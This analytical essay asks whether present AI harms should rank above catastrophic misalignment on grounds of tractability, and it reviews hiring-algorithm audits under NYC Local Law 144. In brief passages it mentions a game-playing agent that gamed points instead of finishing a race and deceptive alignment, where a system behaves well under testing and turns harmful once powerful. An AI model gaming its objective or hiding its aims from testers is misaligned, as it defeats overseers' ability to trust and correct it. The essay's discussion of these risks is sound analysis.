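# Tractability as a reason to rank present AI harms above catastrophic misalignment

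## The argument from tractability and who makes it

The tractability of a problem is, roughly, how far extra effort would reduce it. Some people use tractability to rank the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that discrimination by automated systems, job loss and the concentration of AI markets in a few companies deserve priority because people already know how to address them, by auditing software, enforcing labor law and bringing antitrust cases. Work on keeping a far more capable future AI system from acting against human intent should come second, they argue, because nobody knows how to do it.

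The dispute over priorities sharpened in the spring of 2023. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and researchers signed it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Few critics of the statement denied that AI does harm. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, written for The Atlantic, Wong (2023) described a divide between people who feared a future cataclysm and people who pointed to damage that AI products were already doing.

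### The harms on each side

Systemic harms are large-scale social harms from the use of AI that go beyond any one system. A single biased hiring tool is a defective product, but once most employers in a region screen applicants with similar tools, the same people face rejection everywhere, and fixing one product no longer helps them much. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, lists many such risks, including entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. The argument from tractability usually draws on discrimination, job loss and market concentration. These examples help the argument because each has a body of law or policy behind it, while it would be much harder to name an established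 remedy for an erosion of social trust.

A misaligned AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which a person with bad intentions directs the system, and from accidents, in which the system fails to work as designed. A misaligned system does work as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted, because it is hard to specify an objective completely. In one harmless case they describe, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points circled one spot forever, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. A chatbot that produces abuse is an everyday case. The ranking places catastrophic misalignment, in which a misaligned advanced system causes mass harm or human extinction, below present harms.

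### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Systemic harms have known remedies.
2. No one knows how to reduce the risk of misalignment.
3. Effort should go where it achieves something.

Therefore systemic harms should come first.

This argument is a reconstruction. Critics of the extinction statement have asserted parts of it, but it is hard to find one who commits to every step.

In this argument, a known remedy is a type of intervention that someone has used on similar harms, whether or not it is enforced or works well. Tractability, in the stricter sense that a ranking needs, is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources, such as ten percent more money, would solve. A problem can have a known remedy but low tractability, for instance where a statute has been in force for decades but courts rarely apply it. A problem without a known remedy may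 also be solved quickly once somebody pays for the research. The argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption that extra effort brings progress on problems with a known remedy and very little on problems without one.

Ranking AI harms matters to people who allocate limited resources, since anyone else can worry about both kinds. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited bandwidth, and funding has to follow the priorities society chooses. An article in the science magazine Undark similarly argues that people can in theory attend to every risk, but money and attention are finite.

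The sums at stake for funders are considerable. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) put the foundation Open Philanthropy's funding for alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. For legislators, limited time may matter less than direct conflicts between measures. A rule against the open release of AI models might help keep a dangerous system in few hands, but Richards and colleagues object that it could also hamper efforts to promote transparency and prevent monopolies. A legislature voting on such a rule cannot put both concerns first. Researchers face a similar choice on a smaller scale. Richards and colleagues fear that if a conference requires researchers to answer questionnaires on how their work might contribute to extinction, they may give less thought to whether their results replicate or their models amplify social bias.

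### Raji's remark and the Noema essay

Deborah Raji, then a Mozilla fellow who studied algorithmic bias, made the argument most openly. She told Wong that the "sci-fi narrative" about AI "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". The Atlantic published Wong's article on June 2, 2023, three days after the extinction statement. Just before quoting Raji, Wong lists the areas: racist facial recognition, biased medical diagnoses, sexist recruiting algorithms, copyright infringement, financial scams and nonconsensual pornography.

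Raji seems to use "tractable" to mean ready for work. Her phrase "start working on today" suggests this, as does her comment in the same article that the new federal AI agency Altman had proposed to the Senate would take many decades to come close to existing. In both remarks she measures how soon anyone can act, rather than how much of the problem that action would remove. A regulator could open an investigation into a hiring algorithm tomorrow and still barely reduce discrimination in hiring.

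She also makes no claim about whether misalignment can be reduced. The extinction story would be a distraction if it took attention away from something people could be doing, however well or badly alignment research was going. A reader who takes the remark to mean that misalignment is intractable is adding that claim to what she said.

The premise about known remedies has better support in the same article. Wong lists interventions that researchers had been proposing for about a decade: public documentation of training data and model design, mechanisms for holding companies to account over harmful output, antitrust legislation, and enforcement of existing law on civil rights, intellectual property and consumer protection. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against mass surveillance, told Wong that a store breaks civil-rights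 law if its staff systematically target Black customers, and in his view it makes no difference if an algorithm does the targeting. Civil-rights law is a known remedy in the exact sense, because it has already been used against a similar harm. Wong grants that using such remedies might lower corporate profits, which is one reason they can go unused for years.

Richards and colleagues, who work in computer science, neuroscience and mathematics at McGill, Google and the Université de Montréal, come closest to arguing the whole case. They write that researchers have published rigorous studies of present harms and that "potential solutions have been proposed", but their examples are thin. For facial recognition and fabricated images, they cite the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and a set of recommendations from the World Economic Forum, which are both calls to action rather than remedies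 that someone has tried.

They make two claims about misalignment. The first is that the further ahead one looks in a fast-moving field, the faster the unknowns multiply, until planning around the forecast becomes impractical. The second is that predicting how a superintelligent system might talk people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it may be intellectually interesting, but "doesn't offer concrete mitigation strategies or regulatory steps". They would rather teach the public about AI and build tools against the manipulation that human scammers already use AI to carry out, much as companies train staff and filter email against phishing.

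Both claims are compatible with knowing how to reduce the risk, and the authors describe how they think people can. Any path to extinction would pass through "checkpoints" where people could step in, such as a fully automated supply chain or autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. Work on present problems would then lower the distant risk as a side effect. The authors also want some research on existential risk to continue, and they name work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behavior that emerges without an engineer's intent. Both would count as misalignment research under the definition above, and the authors expect both to bring immediate benefits. They therefore hold that preparing directly for a superintelligence yields little at present, which is a much weaker claim than the second premise.

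Most of the essay argues that extinction by AI is very unlikely, which is a separate point from tractability. It says that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or habitat, and that AI in 2023 did none of these and depended on people for its power, chips and cables. It also compares the risk to an asteroid strike, on which it says governments spend little because a strike is improbable. Whether anyone could deflect an asteroid plays no part in that explanation, so the comparison supports a low probability of extinction but not a conclusion about tractability.

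Richards and colleagues add that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, while putting known harms first does not impair work on existential risk. They describe how this might happen but offer no data. President Biden's executive order on AI is one early piece of evidence that fits poorly with their claim. It came five months after the extinction statement and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement.

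### Speculative risk and intractable risk

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar ranking by a different argument. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet: transformative, slow to spread through the economy, and under the control of people and institutions. If this is right, they argue, systemic risks "become far more important than the catastrophic ones", because systemic risks arise from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests, with the technology amplifying society's existing instabilities. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, with its harsh working conditions and inequality. Their ranking depends on AI being normal in this sense, not on whether anyone has a remedy for inequality.

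They also do not regard misalignment as intractable. They call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and they place the main defense outside the model, in resilient infrastructure and institutions. Citing them therefore supports the conclusion of the argument from tractability but undermines its second premise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's actual objection to catastrophic misalignment is that it is speculative. They call a risk speculative when there is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to limited knowledge, about whether the true risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative because the asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not. The true odds were 0 or 100 percent, the 2 percent reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements,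 and further observation settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. If an analyst puts it at 10 percent over the next decade, that number mostly reflects events that have yet to happen, and studying the present more closely will not remove the doubt.

Narayanan and Kapoor group catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid because the case for it rests on assumptions that research could check. Their example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI system that pursues the goal of making paperclips so literally that it seizes the resources people need to live. They answer that organizations give a system consequential powers only after it has performed reliably in lower-stakes jobs. A robot that ignored traffic laws or stole when told to fetch paperclips quickly would never reach that stage. This is a fair reply to the worry about an overly literal system.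 It has less force against deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well under testing and turns harmful only once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that case separately and rely on better detection, helped by AI tools and inspection of a model's internals.

Whether a risk exists is a separate question from whether anyone can reduce it, so a speculative risk need not be intractable. The observations that ruled out an impact by YR4 would have been just as informative if no one had been able to deflect it. Everyone accepts that nuclear war is a real risk, but a government can't work out from that how much another diplomat or treaty would reduce it. In a ranking, doubt that a harm will happen lowers the problem's importance (the value of solving all of it, weighted by the probability of the harm), while doubt that effort helps lowers its tractability. A critic who discounts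 misalignment because no one has seen a catastrophe, and then calls it intractable for the same reason, has counted one doubt twice. Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one that research could settle, so calling misalignment speculative in their sense concedes that some work on it would achieve something.

### Other grounds for the same ranking

Many critics rank present harms above catastrophic misalignment without mentioning tractability. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that other AI risks are as important as extinction and more urgent because they will arrive sooner. They reasoned that a "rogue human" with AI could do the feared damage long before a rogue machine could. In Scientific American, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna put wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft first because these are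 already happening, whereas they consider the threat to humanity imagined.

The more recent writing follows the same pattern. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, objects that the promise of artificial general intelligence is "tilting the scales" in debates over what AI does to society. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, likens warnings of catastrophe to religious prophecies of the end of the world, and because of the resemblance treats them more as an expression of old anxieties than as a concern for policy.

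Loi and colleagues, writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in September 2025, give the fullest of these later statements, and it fits badly with an argument from tractability. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they reject the method of multiplying a guessed probability of extinction by an enormous number of future lives and letting the product outweigh everything else. They argue that such calculations push aside rights and dignity because these are "less mathematically tractable", meaning harder to put into numbers. A ranking by tractability is also a calculation, about where effort achieves most. A person's claim not to suffer discrimination would stand, on a view that starts from rights, even if audits worked badly.

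## How tractability enters a comparison of problems

Organizations that compare problems for donors usually treat tractability as one of three factors. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, described an early version of this approach when it began looking for causes, rather than single charities, to recommend to large donors. It wanted causes that combined humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy", by which it meant that other funders were investing too little. It assessed these by judgment, without a formula. This search for causes grew into the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

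The formula came from people who wanted to make the headings precise. According to *ITN framework*, a wiki entry whose title abbreviates importance, tractability and neglectedness, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version in late 2014. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours then adopted it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three fractions:

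value / extra dollar = (value / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

The first fraction is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "% more resources" cancels in the same way between the second and the third. That leaves value per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. Neglectedness depends only on how much people already spend. An extra dollar adds 1 percent to a budget of $100, but only a millionth of a percent to a budget of $100 million.

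Cotton-Barratt (2016) called the split "mathematically trivial" in a talk, because the terms it inserts into the quantity of interest cancel out. He defended it by arguing that the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. A funder who can already estimate what a particular grant would achieve does not need the formula.

Tractability, the middle fraction, can't rank two problems by itself. It measures the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in budget would solve, and leaves out the size of the problem and of the budget. If doubling the budget for each would remove a tenth of a minor nuisance and a tenth of a famine, the two score the same. The doubling might cost a million dollars in one case and a billion in the other.

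Medical research shows how much the other two factors can matter. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research money, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. If deaths measure importance, an extra dollar does more good in tuberculosis research unless cancer is at least 12.5 times as tractable, meaning that doubling research would solve at least 12.5 times as large a share of the problem.

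The 80,000 Hours scoring table also gives tractability the narrowest range of the three factors. Its tractability entries run from 0.01 percent to 100 percent of a problem solved by doubling the effort on it, a factor of 10,000. The entries for spending span a factor of a million, and those for importance a factor of 100 million. These ranges are the organization's judgment, not measurements, but anyone who accepts them should expect a gap in importance or spending to outweigh a gap in tractability fairly often.

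### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Problem A is a present harm with an importance of 1. Current spending on it is 10, and doubling that would solve 20 percent of the problem. The extra 10 would therefore produce 0.2 of value, or 0.02 for each extra unit spent.

Problem B stands for an uncertain catastrophe. It has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, so its importance is 10. Doubling resources would solve only 0.5 percent of it, producing 0.05 of value, but current spending is just 1, so the doubling costs 1.

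B wins by a factor of 2.5, although it is 40 times less tractable than A. It has ten times the importance and a tenth of the spending, which together give it a 100-fold head start. The two problems tie only when B is 100 times less tractable, so that a doubling solves 0.2 percent of it. (These figures are averages over a whole doubling. If both problems have logarithmic returns, where each doubling solves the same further share, the very next unit does somewhat more than the average, but by the same factor for both.)

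Modest changes to the inputs reverse the result:

| Case | Importance | Solved by a doubling | Current spending | Value per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 10 | 0.02 |
| B | 10 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| B, if the chance of the loss is 0.1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.005 |
| B, if a doubling solves less | 10 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| B, if others already spend more | 10 | 0.5% | 5 | 0.01 |

A beats B in each of the last three rows, but only one of those rows changes B's tractability. Another lowers the probability of the catastrophe. Two people who agree on how hard the catastrophe is to prevent could still rank the problems differently if one puts its probability at 1 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, because A and B tie at 0.4 percent.

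None of these leads is large enough to give much confidence in the ranking. 80,000 Hours scores each factor, with two points for every tenfold increase, and adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference, and it treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. B's lead over A is less than one point.

The 40-fold gap in tractability also depends on the definition. In everyday speech, people often call a problem tractable when the next dollar would solve a lot of it. Measured that way, an extra unit solves 2 percent of A and 0.5 percent of B, so A is only four times as tractable. The comparison still favors B by a factor of 2.5, because the budget is now counted within tractability instead of separately. Someone who calls a problem tractable because few people have tried to solve it, and then adds a bonus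 for neglect, counts the small budget twice.

These comparisons concern where the next unit of effort should go, which can differ from which problem deserves the most effort in total. Cotton-Barratt calls the first marginal priority and the second absolute priority, and illustrates them with two places to dig for gold. One has a little gold that is very easy to extract, and the other has much more gold in harder ground. The first digger should go to the easy site and the next ten to the larger one. He suggests using marginal priority for individuals and small groups, and absolute priority for discussions of what a whole society should do.

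The public argument over AI mixes the question of how much total effort each problem should get with the question of where additional effort would do the most good. The 2023 extinction statement was about a global priority, which suggests the first question, while a foundation officer with one grant to make needs an answer to the second. Someone could consistently want governments to spend far more on discrimination than on misalignment and still give their own money to alignment research, if they thought few others would fund it.

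### What people mean by "tractable"

80,000 Hours scored tractability, which it calls solvability, on a qualitative scale before it adopted the exact definition. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes the switch to the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. That share might be 10 to 100 percent where progress is easy and perhaps 1 percent where it is slow. Critics who call present harms tractable usually mean something less precise.

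People who call a problem tractable may mean that a remedy exists in principle. Very few problems fail this test. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of building a perpetual motion machine, which seems to fail. Almost nobody is working on it and success would be wonderful, but the work would achieve nothing. Biased hiring software passes easily, since an employer can test it or stop using it. Misalignment passes too, unless no method could make an advanced system follow human intent.

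A more demanding meaning is that a remedy has worked before, whereas a known remedy only needs to have been in use. Scared Straight was an American program that showed young offenders life in jail to frighten them away from crime. More than 30 states adopted it, but it probably caused participants to commit more crimes, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that each dollar spent on it did more than $200 of harm, so doubling its budget would have made the problem worse.

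The same guide quotes David Anderson of the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, who said that perhaps three-quarters or more of rigorously evaluated social programs have small or no effects, and some do harm. His estimate covers social programs in general rather than software audits or antitrust specifically, but it is still a good reason to ask for results before assuming that a familiar remedy for an AI harm works.

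"Tractable" can also mean that people could get a remedy enacted and enforced. A well-designed bill does nothing if the legislature rejects it or the agency in charge has no inspectors. These prospects are hard to judge in advance because political conditions change. Coefficient Giving says it now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, and importance significantly more, partly because a cause that looks intractable in year two may be tractable by year five. It cites its early support for pro-housing campaigners, who later won major reforms in New York and California. A funder's account of its own success is weak evidence for a general rule. But if the rule holds, it weakens confident claims that misalignment is intractable, and equally any claim that a stalled bill on biased software is hopeless.

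Finally, a problem can be tractable in the sense that more resources would produce more of the remedy and so remove more of the harm. Only this sense corresponds to the middle fraction of the formula. The others provide evidence about it, and some problems are tractable in every sense. Lead poisoning kills over 1.5 million people a year, according to Coefficient Giving, yet philanthropists were spending only about $10–15 million a year on it before 2024. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent. There was a tested remedy, a government willing to enforce it, and room for new money to extend similar work.

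At other times, a remedy works well but another donation would add little. Childhood vaccination has worked about as well as any remedy in history. One estimate cited by 80,000 Hours put the cost of saving a life by vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s at about $300 in today's money. According to the guide, there are now no obvious openings for individual donors, because large organizations such as Gavi have taken most of them.

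Research can have the opposite profile, with no remedy yet but a good return on extra effort. 80,000 Hours scores research by expected value, so a 10 percent chance of solving all of a problem counts the same as a certain reduction of 10 percent. Handing out bed nets and working on a new malaria vaccine can both score highly, although bed nets make steady progress and the vaccine work may fail or may remove much of the problem at once.

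The argument from tractability uses more than one of these meanings. Its first two premises concern whether a remedy exists or has a history of use, while the third depends on the meaning in the formula. To connect them, a critic would have to show what extra inspectors, auditors or antitrust lawyers would achieve and compare that with what extra alignment researchers would.

### Where a problem begins and ends

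All three fractions refer to "the problem", and whoever makes the comparison decides what that includes. This choice can settle the ranking before they look at any evidence. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it. Comparing biased hiring software with the whole of misalignment therefore favors present harms. Misalignment has the advantage if one promising line of alignment research is compared with economic inequality as a whole.

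An approach may also be able to solve only part of a problem, however much money it receives. A perfect technique for making AI systems follow their developers' intent would not help if a developer left it out to save time. An audit that removed all bias from hiring software would not stop managers who discriminate without using software. Money can buy steady progress on the part of the problem that an approach addresses while the rest stays the same.

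In the worked example, suppose the 0.5 percent for problem B applies only to the part that technical research can address, which accounts for 30 percent of B's importance. B's marginal value then falls from 0.05 to 0.015, which puts A ahead. But if the remedy for A also addresses only 30 percent of its problem, A's marginal value falls to 0.006 and B is ahead again. A critic who points out the limits of alignment research therefore has to look for similar limits in auditing, labor law and antitrust.

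Widening a problem can also inflate its score. An advocate of alignment research might redefine problem B from preventing a catastrophe to securing the best possible long-term future, raising its importance from 10 to 10,000. Because the researchers, budget and work stay the same, the share of the problem solved by doubling the resources should also fall by a factor of 1,000, to 0.0005 percent, leaving the marginal value unchanged. If the advocate finds such a small share implausible and cuts it only by a factor of 100, B's score rises tenfold with no change in what the money buys.

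The case for present harms is open to a similar mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor's systemic risks include mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. A critic might count the whole list when explaining how much systemic harms matter, but consider only discrimination law when explaining how to reduce them. This would overstate tractability, because civil-rights lawsuits don't become more useful when the problem is widened to include democratic backsliding.

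Spending raises the same issue, because it has to cover the same problem as importance does. 80,000 Hours advises people to assess the two together, since what matters is the ratio between them. An advocate of alignment research breaks this rule by counting every way an advanced system could act against human intent as the problem, but only charitable grants for work labeled "AI safety" as the spending. That leaves out what companies spend on making their products reliable, some of which bears on misalignment. Someone on the other side might count all discrimination in hiring as the problem but only the fees of specialist AI auditors as the spending, which leaves out equality agencies, the courts and employers' own compliance staff.

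Either mistake makes a problem look more neglected than it is. In the worked example, suppose doubling all relevant work would solve 0.5 percent of problem B, and that work costs 3 rather than 1. B's marginal value then drops to about 0.017, slightly below A's.

Work that helps with a problem only as a side effect is hard to count. 80,000 Hours usually leaves it out of the spending figure and lowers the problem's tractability score to compensate. In its example, few institutes study the causes of aging directly, and most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other goals, so doubling the small dedicated budget would speed up progress less than the budget's size suggests. Counting the indirect work as spending, weighted by how much it helps, should give roughly the same answer, as long as the tractability estimate uses the same weighted total.

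The $336 million that Loi and colleagues attribute to Open Philanthropy can't serve as the spending figure for misalignment because it leaves out other donors, governments and AI companies. A comparable total for present harms would count only the part of civil-rights, labor and competition enforcement that deals with AI, then add private lawsuits and companies' own audits. Comparing one foundation's grants with a civil-rights agency's entire budget would make misalignment look neglected, but the grants are only part of the spending on misalignment, and most of the agency's budget goes to work unrelated to AI.

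## What auditing and discrimination law achieve against biased AI

Discrimination has the oldest remedies of the present AI harms. American law has banned discrimination in hiring since 1964, long before employers bought software to sort applicants, so a critic can fairly say that a biased hiring tool needs no new remedy. Someone still has to show that the tool is biased, usually with an audit.

### How an audit works

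In an algorithmic audit, an auditor compares how a system treats different groups of people. For a hiring tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor usually compares the share of each group that advances. For a tool that gives scores, New York City's rules use the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.

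Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The selection rate is 60/200 = 0.30 for men and 33/150 = 0.22 for women. The women's impact ratio is 0.22/0.30, or about 0.73. If the tool had advanced 36 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

The 0.8 mark matters because of the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which American federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The rule is based on the legal idea of disparate impact, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended that. An employer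 can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. A ratio of 0.73 is therefore a reason to investigate a tool, but a court could still find it lawful.

Who sees an audit's results depends on who ordered it. A company that commissions one privately can fix or ignore any problem it finds, and outsiders may never know. Independent researchers usually publish their results. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to test certain hiring and promotion tools every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*.

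The law does not require any action in response to a bad ratio. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how the law was meant to work. Applicants would use the published results to decide where to apply, and employers would choose fairer tools to avoid embarrassment or a federal investigation.

### Audits that led to fixes

Deborah Raji, who called present harms "tractable" in The Atlantic, had already measured the effects of a public audit called Gender Shades. In that audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to balance men and women and lighter and darker skin. In December 2017 they sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++, and in February 2018 they published the results, naming the companies.

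Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within about seven months of the first test. Error rates for darker-skinned women, the group the products had served worst, fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall accuracy also improved.

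Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and the product of Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5 percent. These results suggest that public naming pushed the three named companies to act. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The named companies may also have tuned their products to this particular kind of test. They did not have the photographs, but the Gender Shades paper contained enough detail to rebuild the set.

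The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested whether 189 facial recognition algorithms could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to police. Those decisions followed nationwide protests over racial justice, so it is hard to say how much the audit contributed.

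A second success came from health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra help with complex medical needs. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of how sick the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports.

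Obermeyer and colleagues corrected the algorithm by changing what it predicted. The new version was much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical center. Even so, the case shows that bias can be easy to fix once someone finds the cause, since here it came from one design choice.

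### What the mandatory audits produced

Facial analysis and health care were favorable cases because researchers chose the product and the test, and someone with the power to change the product was willing to do so. Local Law 144 was the first attempt to get similar results from a whole industry by requiring audits.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

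Employers for which no audit was found may not be breaking the law, so these numbers don't show a 95 percent violation rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Of 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

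One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law. The law therefore changed at least one employer's behavior, though not necessarily for the better, because human recruiters also discriminate and nobody has to audit them.

Published audit results look worse in the later evidence than in the early evidence. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and 53 percent of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it seems, because each audit reports many ratios and the second figure includes any audit with even one low ratio. Both samples include only audits that employers or vendors chose to publish.

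That choice probably makes the tools look fairer than they are. In a companion study, audit providers said that, in their experience, many and perhaps most hiring tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues explain that a lawyer might advise against posting because fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant win a much larger case.

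The city did little to change that calculation. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by mid-2025. In December 2025 a review by New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that his staff looked at 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one.

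Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that Local Law 144 remains in force and that New York City has agreed to most of the State Comptroller's recommendations. They expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and benefits if employers expect the same.

### Where the measurements fail

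Some problems with New York's law would remain even if every employer complied. The most common is missing data, because applicants often decline to state their race or sex. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 83 percent lacked this information for at least some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the highest and lowest rates a group might really have:

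selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example did not state their sex, and the men's selection rate stays at 0.30. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 33/200, or 0.165, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.55. If all 50 were women whom the tool advanced, the women's rate would be 83/200, or 0.415, and the ratio would be about 1.38. The same records are therefore compatible with either severe bias against women or a clear advantage for them.

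Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios with enough information for the calculation could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent, which still casts doubt on many apparently clean audits.

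An employer can also post an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants, because auditors may pool records from several companies that use the same tool. Where there are too few real records, auditors may use test data. In some of these cases they generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats real people. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

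An audit of a scoring tool may miss bias even when the data are complete. In *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue that comparing how many people in each group score above the median can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 50 people in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them belong to the first group, the selection rates are 18 percent and 2 percent, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

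More fundamentally, reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes two. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group, and the four-fifths rule is a loose version of it. Equal opportunity requires the same rate for qualified people in every group.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another are qualified, and a tool advances exactly those people. The tool meets the standard of equal opportunity, but its impact ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. To reach 0.8, the employer would have to advance eight unqualified people from the second group or turn away ten qualified people from the first. Equal opportunity is not necessarily the better standard, though, because the employer's idea of who is qualified may be biased, just as medical cost was a biased measure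 of sickness.

These failures of method weaken the claim that the remedy is known, but to different degrees. A city council could quickly replace the median test and require pooled audits to show each employer's results separately. Missing data is harder to fix, because applicants have good reasons not to tell an employer their race, and an auditor who guesses it from names or addresses introduces new errors. No technical work will remove the conflict between definitions of fairness, so a legislature has to choose one and defend its choice.

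Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York's rules leave much of the audit to the auditor's judgment, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that health care researchers also have no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a model in use is biased. People know how to calculate an impact ratio, but they know much less about how to use it to judge whether an employer is using a tool in a discriminatory way.

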